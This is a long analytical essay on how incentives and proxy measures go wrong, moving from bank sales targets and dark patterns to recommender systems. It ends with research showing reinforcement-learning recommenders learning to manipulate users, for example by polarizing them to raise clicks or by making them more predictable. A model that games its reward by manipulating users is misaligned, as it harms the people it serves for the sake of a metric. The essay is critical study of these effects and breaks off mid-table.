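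Now the bank adds a commission of 2. Selling pays 2 an hour and care pays nothing, so the banker gives up care. The banker also works longer, stopping at 42 hours, when another hour would cost 2 in effort. All 42 hours go to selling and are worth 10√(0 × 42) = 0, while the extra effort costs 2. The combined gain falls from 200 to −2, before any allowance for risk. Even a one-cent commission would eliminate care. A negative commission would also fail, because the banker would stop selling.

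The collapse is this sudden because the banker can swap one task for the other at no cost. A more general formula in the paper, with its terms regrouped, allows for partial swaps:

α = (b₁ − k × b₂) / (1 + rσ²/ρ).

Suppose one more hour of selling is worth b₁ to the bank, one more hour of care for customers is worth b₂, and each added hour of selling displaces k hours of care. The net value of an added hour of selling is then b₁ − kb₂. If b₁ is 3, b₂ is 4 and k is ½, the net value is 1, so the bank should pay a commission of 1, not 3, even with a perfect measure of sales. If b₂ is 8 instead, the net value is −1 and the bank should not reward sales at all. Measuring sales more accurately would not help, because the care that selling displaces would still be unmeasured.

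### Which other activities to permit

Holmström and Milgrom also asked which private activities an employer should allow at work. Suppose the banker could run a small business from the desk, and the bank can ban or allow it but cannot limit the hours. Each hour of selling is now worth a constant p to the bank, and t hours of the private business earn the banker v(t), with each hour earning less than the one before.

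The banker keeps at the private business until another hour would earn only α, the commission for an hour of selling. Total working time depends only on α, so each private hour replaces an hour of selling. Proposition 3 states that the bank should permit the activity only if

v(t) > p × t,

where t is the time the banker would choose to spend on it. A higher commission makes t smaller, so the bank can give well-rewarded sellers more freedom.

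Proposition 4 gives the best commission:

α = p / (1 + rσ²/ρ).

If sales become harder to measure, σ² rises and the best commission falls. The banker would then spend more time on private business, so the bank should ban more of it. The table shows this for p = 10 and v(t) = 16√t, with the same cost of effort as before.

| | Sales measured well | Sales measured badly |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of measurement error, rσ² | 0.3125 | 1.5 |
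| Response to commission, ρ | 1.25 | 1 |
| Best commission, α | 8 | 4 |
| Private hours if allowed, t | 1 | 4 |
| Private earnings, v(t) | 16 | 32 |
| Value of those hours to the bank, p × t | 10 | 40 |
| Best rule | permit | ban |

The private business is equally productive in both columns, but the bank bans it in the second because a banker with weak incentive pay would spend too long on it. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that this explains the rigid rules of bureaucracies, where good work is hard to measure. A separate branch of economics studies how much discretion to give someone whose aims differ from one's own.

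### Where the model fits and where it fails

Proposition 1 describes the bank's basic mistake fairly well. Staff neglected an essential part of the job because the incentive scheme gave it too little weight. The bank's eventual remedy was close to the model's. It abolished product sales goals in October 2016 and then raised the share of fixed pay.

Propositions 3 and 4 are a poor guide to what staff did, because the private activities in them benefit only the worker. A higher commission discourages staff from running a business from the desk, which lowers measured sales, but encourages them to open unauthorized accounts, which raises measured sales. If a real sale takes an hour and a false one takes five minutes, an hour of faking sales at a commission of 4 per sale earns 48 instead of 4. At a commission of 8, it earns 96 instead of 8. If a bank followed Proposition 3 and gave its best-paid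 sellers the most freedom, those sellers would also have the most to gain from abusing it.

The paper's rules for permitting activities leave out manipulation, though the paper discusses it elsewhere. It cites a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a test used to rate the teacher. According to a footnote, pay in such cases should balance the waste from manipulation against the gain from real work.

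Software also differs from the model's banker, who will provide 40 hours of care and selling for a fixed wage. Many real bankers care about their customers, but software that cross-sells to maximize revenue has no such concern.

Pressure drove employees at Wells Fargo more than pay did. Lawyers for the independent directors read 1,341 records of employees who had left after investigations, and these employees often blamed pressure but rarely mentioned bonuses. The lawyers did not choose the records at random, and people may prefer to blame their managers. Still, Tolstedt told examiners in 2010 that the bank capped branch incentives at 10% to 20% of cash pay. The model leaves out the fear of dismissal, which probably acted like a very steep commission for anyone just short of the target.

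### Added actions or added pressure

Wells Fargo is an awkward example of harm from a wider action space, because staff could already take most of the actions involved. By 2002, staff at a Colorado branch had issued debit cards without customers' consent. The bank added products and packages for staff to sell over the years, but there is little sign that a new power over accounts set off the growth in misconduct. The sales goal clearly did change, and the OCC says it rose every year from 2002 until 2013. In the terms used for the shop's software, the proxy was hackable from the start, and pressure led more people to look for ways to exploit it.

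Differences between regions support the same conclusion. Staff across the country presumably used much the same systems, yet California and Arizona, where managers were known for applying pressure, had far more possible simulated funding per employee than other states. The 2004 investigator also reported that two other banks had far fewer dismissals after they revised their sales incentives. This is weaker evidence, because dismissals can also fall when a bank detects less misconduct.

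The years after 2013 are harder to interpret because the bank lowered its goals slightly, newspapers exposed the misconduct, and managers paid more attention to it at about the same time. Allegations fell, but the bank paused its active monitoring from December 2013 to about July 2014, so weaker detection could explain some of the decline. Account records are more informative because they don't depend on anyone reporting a colleague. Possible simulated funding declined steadily from late 2013 to July 2015, including during the pause, while the funding rate rose from below 80% in 2012 to above 95% by 2016. Lower goals probably helped, but fear of exposure may have helped as much.

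The actions available to staff still mattered. If the bank's systems had refused to open an account until the customer confirmed it, pressure alone could not have produced so many unauthorized accounts. Staff would still have talked customers into accounts they didn't need, as some did in Arizona. That would also have been harmful, but customers could have refused. After the scandal, the bank began automatically emailing customers when someone opened an account in their name, and requiring documented consent before checking an applicant's credit record.

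### Payment protection insurance in Britain

In August 2013 Tolstedt and other executives travelled to London and Stockholm to learn from European banks. The bank's chief risk officer had encouraged talks with them because British regulators were already examining how banks sold their products. The largest British scandal concerned payment protection insurance, which covers a borrower's repayments after illness or the loss of a job. Banks sold it alongside loans and credit cards. Many buyers could never have claimed successfully, for example because they were self-employed, and some did not know they had bought the insurance. Lenders eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation.

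The British case is closer to the shop's pre-ticked warranty. Unwanted accounts often cost Wells Fargo money, whereas the insurance was very profitable, so the British banks had little reason to stop by their own measure of success. Lenders also controlled the moment of sale, when borrowers were anxious to get the loan and unlikely to compare prices. British authorities responded by generally barring lenders, from 2012, from selling the insurance together with the loan or for seven days afterwards, although lenders could still try to make as much money from it as possible.

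## Online cross-selling that also controls the screen, the price and the timing

The British waiting period restricted when lenders could make one kind of offer. An online shop controls the timing of all its offers and also designs the page where customers respond to them. It can change the wording of a button or the step at which a fee appears, show the new version to half its visitors, and count the extra sales within days.

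### From the next offer to the next action

Early cross-selling software picked the "next best offer", the product that a customer seemed most likely to buy. Newer software picks the "next best action", which can include the channel, the timing and the discount, or a decision not to contact the customer. *Building a Next Best Action model using reinforcement learning*, a guide from the technology consultancy Grid Dynamics, explains that most older methods maximize clicks or sales from a single contact, while the newer ones plan a series of contacts with a longer-term goal.

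Marketing researchers had mostly studied these decisions one at a time. A table of earlier research in *“Adaptive” Learning* has separate entries for cross-selling, catalogue mailing, choice of channel and pricing for existing customers. Combining these decisions multiplies the number of possible actions. A shop that only chooses which of five products to offer has five actions. If it can also choose among three channels, seven days, four discounts and six page designs, it has 5 × 3 × 7 × 4 × 6 = 2,520 actions, and it may still score them all by revenue.

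Many of the added actions help customers. Software that can wait may offer a tent in spring instead of November, and a discount saves the buyer money. Control over page design is riskier because the software can get more people to accept an offer without improving it, for example by making the "no" button hard to find.

### A system that learned when to write to donors

A group at IBM was one of the first to apply reinforcement learning to marketing. *Empirical comparison of various reinforcement learning strategies for sequential targeted marketing* (Abe, Pednault and colleagues, 2002) tested several methods on about two years of monthly appeals from an American charity. The system's "state" summarized a donor's history, such as how recently and generously the donor had given and how many appeals the charity had sent. Each month the system had two actions, to send a letter or not. Its reward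 was the donation minus the 68-cent cost of a letter.

The usual method sent a letter whenever the expected donation exceeded the cost. The IBM system also counted what the letter would do to later donations:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × Q(s′, a′).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a with a donor in state s, and r is the expected profit this month. s′ is the donor's state next month, a′ is the best action in that state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future profit counts.

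Suppose a letter brings in $1 on average, for a profit of $0.32, but reduces what the donor will be worth next month from $2 to $1. With γ at 0.9, sending is worth $0.32 + 0.9 × $1 = $1.22 and waiting is worth 0.9 × $2 = $1.80, so the learning system waits, while the usual method sends the letter.

In simulations built from the charity's records, planning ahead earned more than treating each appeal separately. The group later used a retailer's records to estimate that a learned mailing policy could raise store profits by 7% to 8%. Both results depend on how well a model of past behaviour predicts the response to a new policy. Li and Abe (2011) extended the approach to cross-selling over time in *Temporal Cross-Selling Optimization Using Action Proxy-Driven Reinforcement Learning*.

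The reward contained no measure of how donors felt. A longer horizon protects people from annoyances that later cost the organization money, such as too many letters, but it can increase the reward for other harms. If a system counts only one month of revenue, a customer who overlooks a $15 monthly charge is worth $15. With γ at 0.9, and if the customer never notices, the same charge is worth 15 / (1 − 0.9) = $150. IBM's system could not exploit this because it could only choose whether to send a letter.

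### Designs that sold a data-protection plan

Dark patterns are page designs that confuse people or make it hard for them to act on their preferences. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) reports the first public experiments on how well these designs work. In the first experiment, nearly 2,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the online population, spent about ten minutes answering questions about themselves. They then saw an offer for a data protection and credit monitoring plan that was free at first and then billed monthly. Each person saw a randomly chosen version of the offer page.

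| Version | What people had to do to refuse | Share who signed up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Click "Decline" | 11% |
| Mild | Click "Other options", refuse again and give a reason | 26% |
| Aggressive | Do much the same, then wait through timed information screens and answer a confusing question | 42% |

Every page offered the same plan, so the pages caused the differences. If everyone who accepted on the plain page would also have accepted on the aggressive one, about three quarters of the aggressive page's subscribers signed up because of its design. That page also made many people angry, which might deter a company that cares about its reputation. The mild page produced no such backlash, and it worked especially well on people with less education.

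In a second, larger experiment that tested the designs separately, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best, while urging people to act immediately did little. They also found that when a page used dark patterns, about as many people accepted a monthly fee of $38.99 as accepted $8.99. Fewer people should accept the higher price if they are weighing the offer, so when the acceptance rate barely changes, a sale is poor evidence that the buyer thought the plan was worth the money.

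The experiments don't measure what customers would lose. People believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers took no payments and explained the deception afterwards, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. Those who signed up might have cancelled during the free period or paid for years.

The people who gave in may also not have cared much either way. A later study of privacy settings, which Strahilevitz co-wrote, makes this less likely to be the full explanation. UChicago Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive* reports that manipulative designs led more people to accept targeted advertising even when the researchers had told them to protect their privacy. The instruction helped somewhat, but many people still chose the setting they were supposed to avoid.

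### Fees that appear at the last step

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed real purchases from an experiment at StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets. In early 2014 StubHub began to include its fees, about 15% of the ticket price, in the prices that visitors saw from the start. In August 2015 it split several million American visitors into two groups. Half continued to see full prices, and the other half saw the fees only at the checkout.

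Showing fees only on the last page raised revenue per visitor by about 21%. Visitors were 14% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought chose seats that cost 5.7% more on average. Visitors were also 19% more likely to select a ticket, but 45% less likely to buy once they reached the last page and saw the full price. Sales still rose because so many more people reached that page.

Experience with the site gave people limited protection, since showing fees late still raised revenue by 15% among those with at least ten earlier visits. Buyers who were shown fees late were also 3.3% less likely to abandon StubHub over the following year. Blake and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because buying a ticket also teaches people that the site is reliable. But a company that tracked only lost customers would have seen no reason to stop showing fees late.

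The test had a weakness, since visitors shown the fees late could have bought the best seats before the others got to them. An earlier StubHub experiment avoided this by varying when fees were shown by event instead of by visitor. In 2012 the site showed full prices from the start for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches and added the fees later for the rest. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for the full-price matches, and those who did buy chose cheaper seats. This is weaker evidence of the same effect, because chance alone would produce a difference in purchases at least that large about 8% of the time.

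Showing fees late doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues discuss a study of 34,000 customers of a German cinema that delayed showing its surcharge for 3D films. More people started a purchase, but more dropped out at the end, and the two effects cancelled out. StubHub's visitors had many seats at different prices to compare, which may be why the delayed fees misled them more.

The 21% is a gain in revenue, and customers' losses could be much smaller. Suppose a fan can pay a total of $100 for a seat worth $130 to them, or $115 for one worth $144. The first leaves a surplus of $30 and the second $29. Before fees, the prices are $87 and $100, so the second seat looks better by $1. A fan who chooses it spends $15 more and ends up $1 worse off. Someone who would otherwise have stayed at home can lose more. If the second seat is worth $102 to them, it looks worth buying at $100, but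 they lose $13 by paying $115. People who give up at the checkout lose only time. In an early draft, Blake, Coey and colleagues (2015) set out to estimate the total loss with a model of how badly buyers misjudge prices, but the 2020 paper's main results concern purchases and revenue.

StubHub is a clearer example of an added action than the Wells Fargo sales targets. The site varied the point at which it showed the fee, and the random assignment means that a change in its customers can't explain the result. After the experiment, StubHub showed everyone the fees late in the purchase, and sellers began to list better seats.

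### The case against Amazon Prime

Amazon's Prime subscription includes fast delivery, video and music for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over how people joined and left Prime. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) also named three executives. It alleged that Amazon judged the department running Prime by its number of subscribers and the online cancellation process by how many cancellations it prevented.

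According to the FTC, the Prime department regularly tested new checkout page designs. On one page, a large orange button offered free two-day shipping, while a small blue link read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom. Anyone who clicked the button joined Prime, even if they never completed the order.

The FTC also described a delivery page that preselected free shipping with a Prime trial. This was less drastic than the pre-ticked warranty in the shop, because choosing that option did not enrol customers immediately but took them to a page where they could join or decline.

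The FTC alleged that Amazon executives knew many people were joining by accident and rejected clearer pages because they reduced sign-ups. It said that Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president, told staff in June 2019 to fix the problem only if they could keep subscriber numbers up. It quoted an internal memo warning of a "shock" to business performance if Amazon clarified the enrolment process.

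The FTC counted at least six clicks to cancel Prime on a computer. Amazon called the process Iliad, after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. Members who pressed "End Membership" had to get through three more pages that advertised benefits and offered other payment plans. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites a report, based on internal documents, that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, though other events may have contributed. Amazon called the FTC's claims false.

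### What the court decided and what Amazon accepted

The main law in the case was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. It requires companies that sell subscriptions that renew automatically online to state the terms clearly before taking billing details, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to cancel. On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled on the points he considered clear enough to settle without a trial and left the rest to a jury (*Order*, 2025).

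| Question | Status before the trial |
|---|---|
| Does the law apply to Prime? | Decided: yes |
| Did Amazon take billing details before it disclosed the terms? | Decided: yes, in violation of the law |
| Were the terms clear and conspicuous? | Left to the jury |
| Did customers give informed consent? | Left to the jury |
| Was there a simple way to cancel? | Left to the jury |
| Would executives Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani be liable for Amazon's violations? | Decided: yes |
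| Would Grandinetti be liable? | Left to the jury |

The judge found one violation, which concerned the order of the pages. The two sides still disputed whether the designs tricked people, and both had evidence. The FTC had one internal Amazon document that called unintentional enrolment "an unspoken cancer" and another that gave Iliad's goal as retaining members who tried to cancel. Amazon's employees testified that few people joined by accident, and its experts said that shoppers understood the pages. Amazon also offered at least four other ways to cancel, including by phone and online chat, but the FTC replied that members rarely used them.

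The trial began on 22 September, and the parties settled on its fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and to put $1.5 billion into a fund for refunds. In the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), Amazon, Lindsay and Ghani neither admitted nor denied the allegations, except where the order stated otherwise. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, but no court has tested that figure.

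The settlement also restricts how Amazon can design the pages. Amazon must provide a clear way to decline, name Prime in its invitations to join, and show the price and automatic renewal on the sign-up page. Members must be able to cancel easily, without delay, and through the same medium they used to join. California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* reports that Amazon said these requirements largely match what it had already done for several years. That is at most partly true, since the court's order dates a major change to the checkout to October 2022 and a shorter cancellation process to March 2023.

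### When easier enrolment helps customers

Amazon can reasonably argue that a prominent offer also serves people who want Prime. A shopper who would otherwise pay $5.99 for delivery three times a month saves $17.97 in delivery fees with a $14.99 membership, and might never have looked for it. The Verge Today's *Amazon prime ftc dark patterns lawsuit* reports that the FTC attributed a stronger version of this argument to Lindsay, that even people who joined unknowingly would see what a great programme it was and stay.

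Whether the argument holds depends partly on how easily customers can cancel. Suppose a plain page gets 10 sign-ups, 9 of them from people who want the service, and a more prominent page gets 20, 14 of them from people who want it. Each wanted membership is worth $30 to the customer after the fee. An unwanted one costs the customer $15 if they can cancel easily after the first charge, and $45 if canceling takes three months.

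| | Sign-ups | Total benefit if cancelling is easy | Total benefit if cancelling is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 10 | 9 × 30 − 1 × 15 = $255 | 9 × 30 − 1 × 45 = $225 |
| Prominent page | 20 | 14 × 30 − 6 × 15 = $330 | 14 × 30 − 6 × 45 = $150 |

The prominent page doubles sign-ups whether or not customers can cancel easily, but it helps them overall if they can and hurts them if they can't. A company that tests its enrolment and cancellation pages separately, and scores both by subscriber numbers, would miss this difference.

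The real proportions at Amazon are not public. The company surveyed members who cancelled and estimated how many subscribers did not know they had joined, but the results are redacted in the public version of the FTC's complaint. Staying subscribed is weak evidence that people came to like Prime, because people who don't know they are members also stay. Use of the service is better evidence, and the court's order cites data showing that many people who started to cancel but did not finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days.

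The settlement also took use into account, promising automatic refunds of up to $51 to people who had joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three benefits in any 12-month period. Free delivery did not count as a benefit if the customer would have received it without Prime. Amazon could have used its records of this use to judge its sign-up pages by how many new members went on to use the service.

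## Feeds that manage a whole session, and the incentive to change the user, 2012 to 2024

In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos mainly by how long people watched instead of how often they clicked. Over the following years, YouTube, Facebook and other services also let their software do more than rank a list. It could start the next video, keep adding posts to the bottom of a page, and send messages to people who had left. The change in what the services measured caused different problems from the change in what their software could do.

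### From views to watch time

YouTube's problems with using views as a measure grew when its software got better at increasing them. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director there, told Tandon of *Businessworld* that the company launched a machine-learning system in 2011 to maximize views. Views rose a lot, but some of the sessions with the most views seemed to be the worst for viewers. In one, a person looking for a boxing match clicked on four videos of people talking about the fight, all with misleading thumbnails, before finding the fight itself, and each of those clicks counted as a success. YouTube already judged itself by views, so the stronger optimizer mainly exposed a weakness in an existing measure.

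Suppose the viewer watches 30 seconds of each of four wrong videos and then 10 minutes of the fight. Misleading the viewer produces five views instead of one, but only 12 minutes of watch time instead of 10. If a quarter of viewers give up just before they reach the fight, average watch time falls to 9.5 minutes, less than if they had all been shown the fight first.

YouTube switched to watch time in March 2012, and views fell by almost 20% in a day. A few months later, in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told video creators that its suggestions now aimed to increase viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". The proxy was now how much a video added to viewing over the whole session, so a short video that people watched to the end had no automatic advantage.

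YouTube reported that watch time rose immediately. Goodrow told Tandon that it was the second-largest increase the company had seen, and that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails started to disappear. The rise in watch time is weak evidence that viewers benefited, because the software now maximized watch time. The decline in misleading videos is better evidence, although YouTube gave no count. The company also argued that people who watch more are happier with what they find, which is plausible as long as they choose each video themselves.

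### Surveys and "valued watchtime"

By 2021 YouTube had qualified that argument. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The company did not want viewers to regret the time they spent, so it began to measure what it calls valued watchtime. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their watchtime as valued only if they give it four or five. By this measure, a 15-minute lesson rated five stars counts for more than an hour of clips rated two.

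Most people do not answer YouTube's surveys, so it trains a model to predict their answers and tests it on real answers held out of the training. Stray explains that services add predictions like these to a scoring formula, alongside predicted clicks, comments and viewing time. The weight given to each prediction can change which video ranks higher. Suppose people will watch video A for 12 minutes on average, with a 20% chance of a high rating, and video B for 9 minutes, with a 90% chance. If the formula gives one point per minute and adds the chance of a high rating multiplied by 2, A wins by 12.4 to 10.8, but if it multiplies that chance by 5, B wins by 13.5 to 13.

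Surveys have limits too. Stray notes that people tire of them and that some kinds of people answer more than others, which makes the predictions less accurate. The questions also concern single videos, so a viewer could honestly give five stars to each of six videos and still regret watching all six on a work night.

YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone either. Goodrow wrote that some people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube does not want to recommend them. Human evaluators judge samples of videos, a model extends their judgements to the rest, and the software demotes whatever it classes as borderline. This rule restricts what the recommender can do, however well a video scores. Such restrictions don't necessarily reduce watch time, which rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when YouTube demoted sensational tabloid material.

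### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook changed its measure in January 2018, announcing that its feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family. It called these conversations "meaningful social interactions". According to Stray, Facebook's research framed the idea in terms of well-being. The company wanted people to spend less time passively watching videos and more time talking to people they knew.

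Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe the scoring system in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, whether it was part of a friendly conversation or a quarrel. A family photo with 60 likes and one substantial comment would score 60 + 30 = 90 points, while a political post with 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and eight substantial comments would score 10 + 100 + 240 = 350.

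According to the documents, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it spread better. Like YouTube's uploaders with their thumbnails, they were giving the ranking system new options that suited its measure. Staff suggested remedies, and Hagey and Horwitz reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, resisted some of them because he feared they would reduce interactions. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That fairly answers the claim that the new formula divided society, but not the narrower claim that it rewarded angry posts. The documents show that staff saw this happening, but they are weak evidence of how much it harmed the average user.

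YouTube in 2012 and Facebook in 2018 changed the score their software used to order a list, and people outside the companies then adapted to the new score. Neither company needed to give its software a new kind of action for this to happen.

### Autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications

Other changes left the score alone and gave the software more to do.

| Added action | What the user no longer has to do | Measure it tends to raise |
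|---|---|---|
| Autoplay starts another video | Choose to continue | Watch time |
| Endless scrolling loads more posts | Ask for another page | Time spent, posts seen |
| Notifications call people back | Decide to open the app | Return visits |

A company can test each feature as it would test a new ranking, by giving it to half its users and checking whether engagement goes up. But these features also change what engagement indicates. Suppose 100 people finish a video, and 40 of them would choose to watch a second, 10-minute video. Without autoplay, watch time grows by 400 minutes, all of it chosen. If autoplay keeps 70 people watching, it grows by 700 minutes. Some of the 30 extra viewers are glad to be spared a click and others just haven't stopped the video yet, but their minutes count equally toward watch time.

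Watch time was a reasonable measure in 2012 partly because people had to pick the next video. Autoplay made it weaker evidence of what they wanted to watch, even though the formula stayed the same, just as warranty sales are weaker evidence of demand when a shop adds a warranty to every order.

The same features can be useful. Someone playing an album wants the next song to start, and most people want to know when a friend has replied. Goodrow told Tandon that he hoped to build a platform on which the user would not have to "put in any energy" and would still see videos they loved. Removing effort benefits users, but effort is also one of the few signs that they want to go on. Experiments that switch these features off show their effect much better than engagement does.

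### Counting what happens after the click

Most recommenders chose whatever would get the best immediate response. Reinforcement learning made it practical to count later responses too. IBM's system had already done this for charity letters, but recommenders had far more actions to choose from. Each action was a slate, the combination of items shown on a page. Choosing three videos from only 20 gives 1,140 possible slates, and YouTube had on the order of 100 million videos.

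Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, made the problem manageable with a method called SlateQ. It assumes that a user picks at most one item from a slate and that items nobody clicks on have no further effect. The value of a slate is then

Q(slate) = Σ P(user clicks i) × Q(i),

where Q(i) is the engagement that item i brings at once plus the engagement expected afterwards. Suppose a quiz clip brings 10 minutes now and 5 later, while a lecture brings 8 now and 12 later. A short-sighted recommender values the quiz more highly, at 10 against 8. SlateQ values the lecture more highly, at 20 against 15. If people click on the quiz half the time and on the lecture 40% of the time, the slate is worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 15.5 minutes.

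In 2019 Ie and colleagues reported a three-week test on YouTube's homepage. For a small share of users, they replaced the ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with one that also counted engagement on later visits within a fixed number of days. The network's structure and inputs stayed the same. These users' sessions had more engagement time than the control group's, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant.

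Another team at Google, Chen and colleagues, adapted REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that makes a choice more likely when high rewards follow it. A large service usually has to train such a system on records of what its existing recommender showed people, and those records reflect the old recommender's habits. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by giving each recorded choice a weight:

weight = (chance that the new policy makes this choice) / (chance that the old policy made it).

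*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of the problem with ten items, with rewards from 1 for item 1 to 10 for item 10. The old recommender showed the lowest-reward items most often. A system trained on its records without the correction favoured items 5 and 6, and showed item 10 less than 5% of the time. Its average reward works out to 5.5. With the correction, the system found item 10.

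That is an improvement if the reward is right. If the reward is a flawed proxy, an uncorrected system has some crude protection because it stays close to the reference policy that people already know. The correction lets the system move further from that policy. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) still uses this approach, training a large recommender on the total reward from a whole sequence of interactions.

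A longer horizon is a change of measure. The software still recommends from the same videos and counts minutes or clicks, but the count now includes those that come later. Recommendations always had some influence on what people wanted next, and once later clicks count, that influence can raise the software's score.

### Why a more predictable user is worth more

In a simple hypothetical case, a recommender shows one item at a time and earns a point for each click. The user has varied interests and clicks on about half of the items. The recommender could instead show a narrow kind of video that the user clicks on only 30% of the time at first. After seeing three of these videos, the user develops a taste for them and clicks on 80% of the ones that follow.

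| Recommendations counted | Clicks from varied videos | Clicks from the narrow kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 22.5 |

A recommender that counts only the next click never starts recommending the narrow videos, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. One that counts clicks over more than five recommendations does better by accepting some missed clicks at first and then serving the changed user. It can learn to do this without representing persuasion, by finding in its records or by trial and error that higher totals tend to follow these early recommendations.

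The numbers would be the same if the narrow kind were jazz and the user came to love it. Good teachers also accept a few dull lessons for the sake of later interest. But the click count doesn't measure whether the user would approve of the change, and a recommender that maximizes clicks will make a change the user would disapprove of if it yields as many clicks as one they would approve of.

Optimizing for long-term engagement can lead a recommender to choose better material. In one of Ie and colleagues' simulations, a short-sighted recommender chose items with an average quality of −0.51. The best long-horizon version raised this to −0.39 and increased total engagement by about 2.4%, because the simulated users stayed longer after seeing good items. As *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains, the recommender had to give up some immediate engagement to steer users towards better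 topics. Giving up immediate engagement for later gains also produced the narrow videos in the table, so the result depends on how people respond to what they see.

### Changing the audience without changing the reward

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) noted that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, either by altering their interests or by driving the unpredictable ones away. They asked whether a different training method could lead a system to make its users easier to predict even if its reward stayed the same.

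In one test by Krueger and colleagues, each player played a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so a player that always defects averages −0.5 and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers rewarded players only for the current round, and the players almost always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many players side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, players then often learned to cooperate. The selection step compared players after several rounds, so it favoured those whose earlier moves had improved their later scores.

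Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site. The recommender chose which type of article to put at the top, and seeing that type made users more interested in it. Users who liked the top article came back more often, and others gradually stopped coming. Across 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the audience typically collapsed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training changed users more only if the learners were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate learners changed users less than the ordinary system did, perhaps because they were not good enough to discover that changing users could improve their results.

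The researchers also tried a remedy, moving learners between separate groups of users so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. It worked well in the game but failed in the news simulation. Giving a recommender a short-term objective may therefore offer less protection than it seems to if engineers then choose among versions by their longer-term results.

### Polarize first, then satisfy

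Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a causal definition of user tampering. A recommendation can affect a user's opinions, which affect later clicks, which supply the reward. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend had recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This test is clear in a simulation, but on a real service nobody can observe what the system would have learned under that condition.

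Their simulation had five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side raised partisan users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

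To see why this creates an incentive, suppose each opposing article raises the chance of a click on a left-wing article by a tenth of its current value. Showing thirty left-wing articles brings 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles first raises the chance to its limit, so the 23 left-wing articles that follow bring about 17 clicks. The few clicks on the right-wing articles bring the total to 18.

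The trained system followed much the same plan. With left-wing users it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes, showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then served left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left the centrist alone, since it had no way to make that user click more. The pattern also appeared with simulated users who were not part of the training.

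A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a further cause for concern, because training repeatedly produced the harmful plan even though a milder one did nearly as well. The result also suggests that a company in this position would give up little by forbidding the harmful plan.

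### Measuring a shift in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to detect such changes before a company launches a recommender. Their simulation represented each preference as a direction on a circle. Users started near one direction, but users with certain other preferences chose more consistently, which made them easier to satisfy. Users also tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected to see.

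Carroll and colleagues scored the chosen items three times. The first score used the preferences users had by then, as ordinary engagement does. The second used the preferences they had started with. The third used the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
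|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

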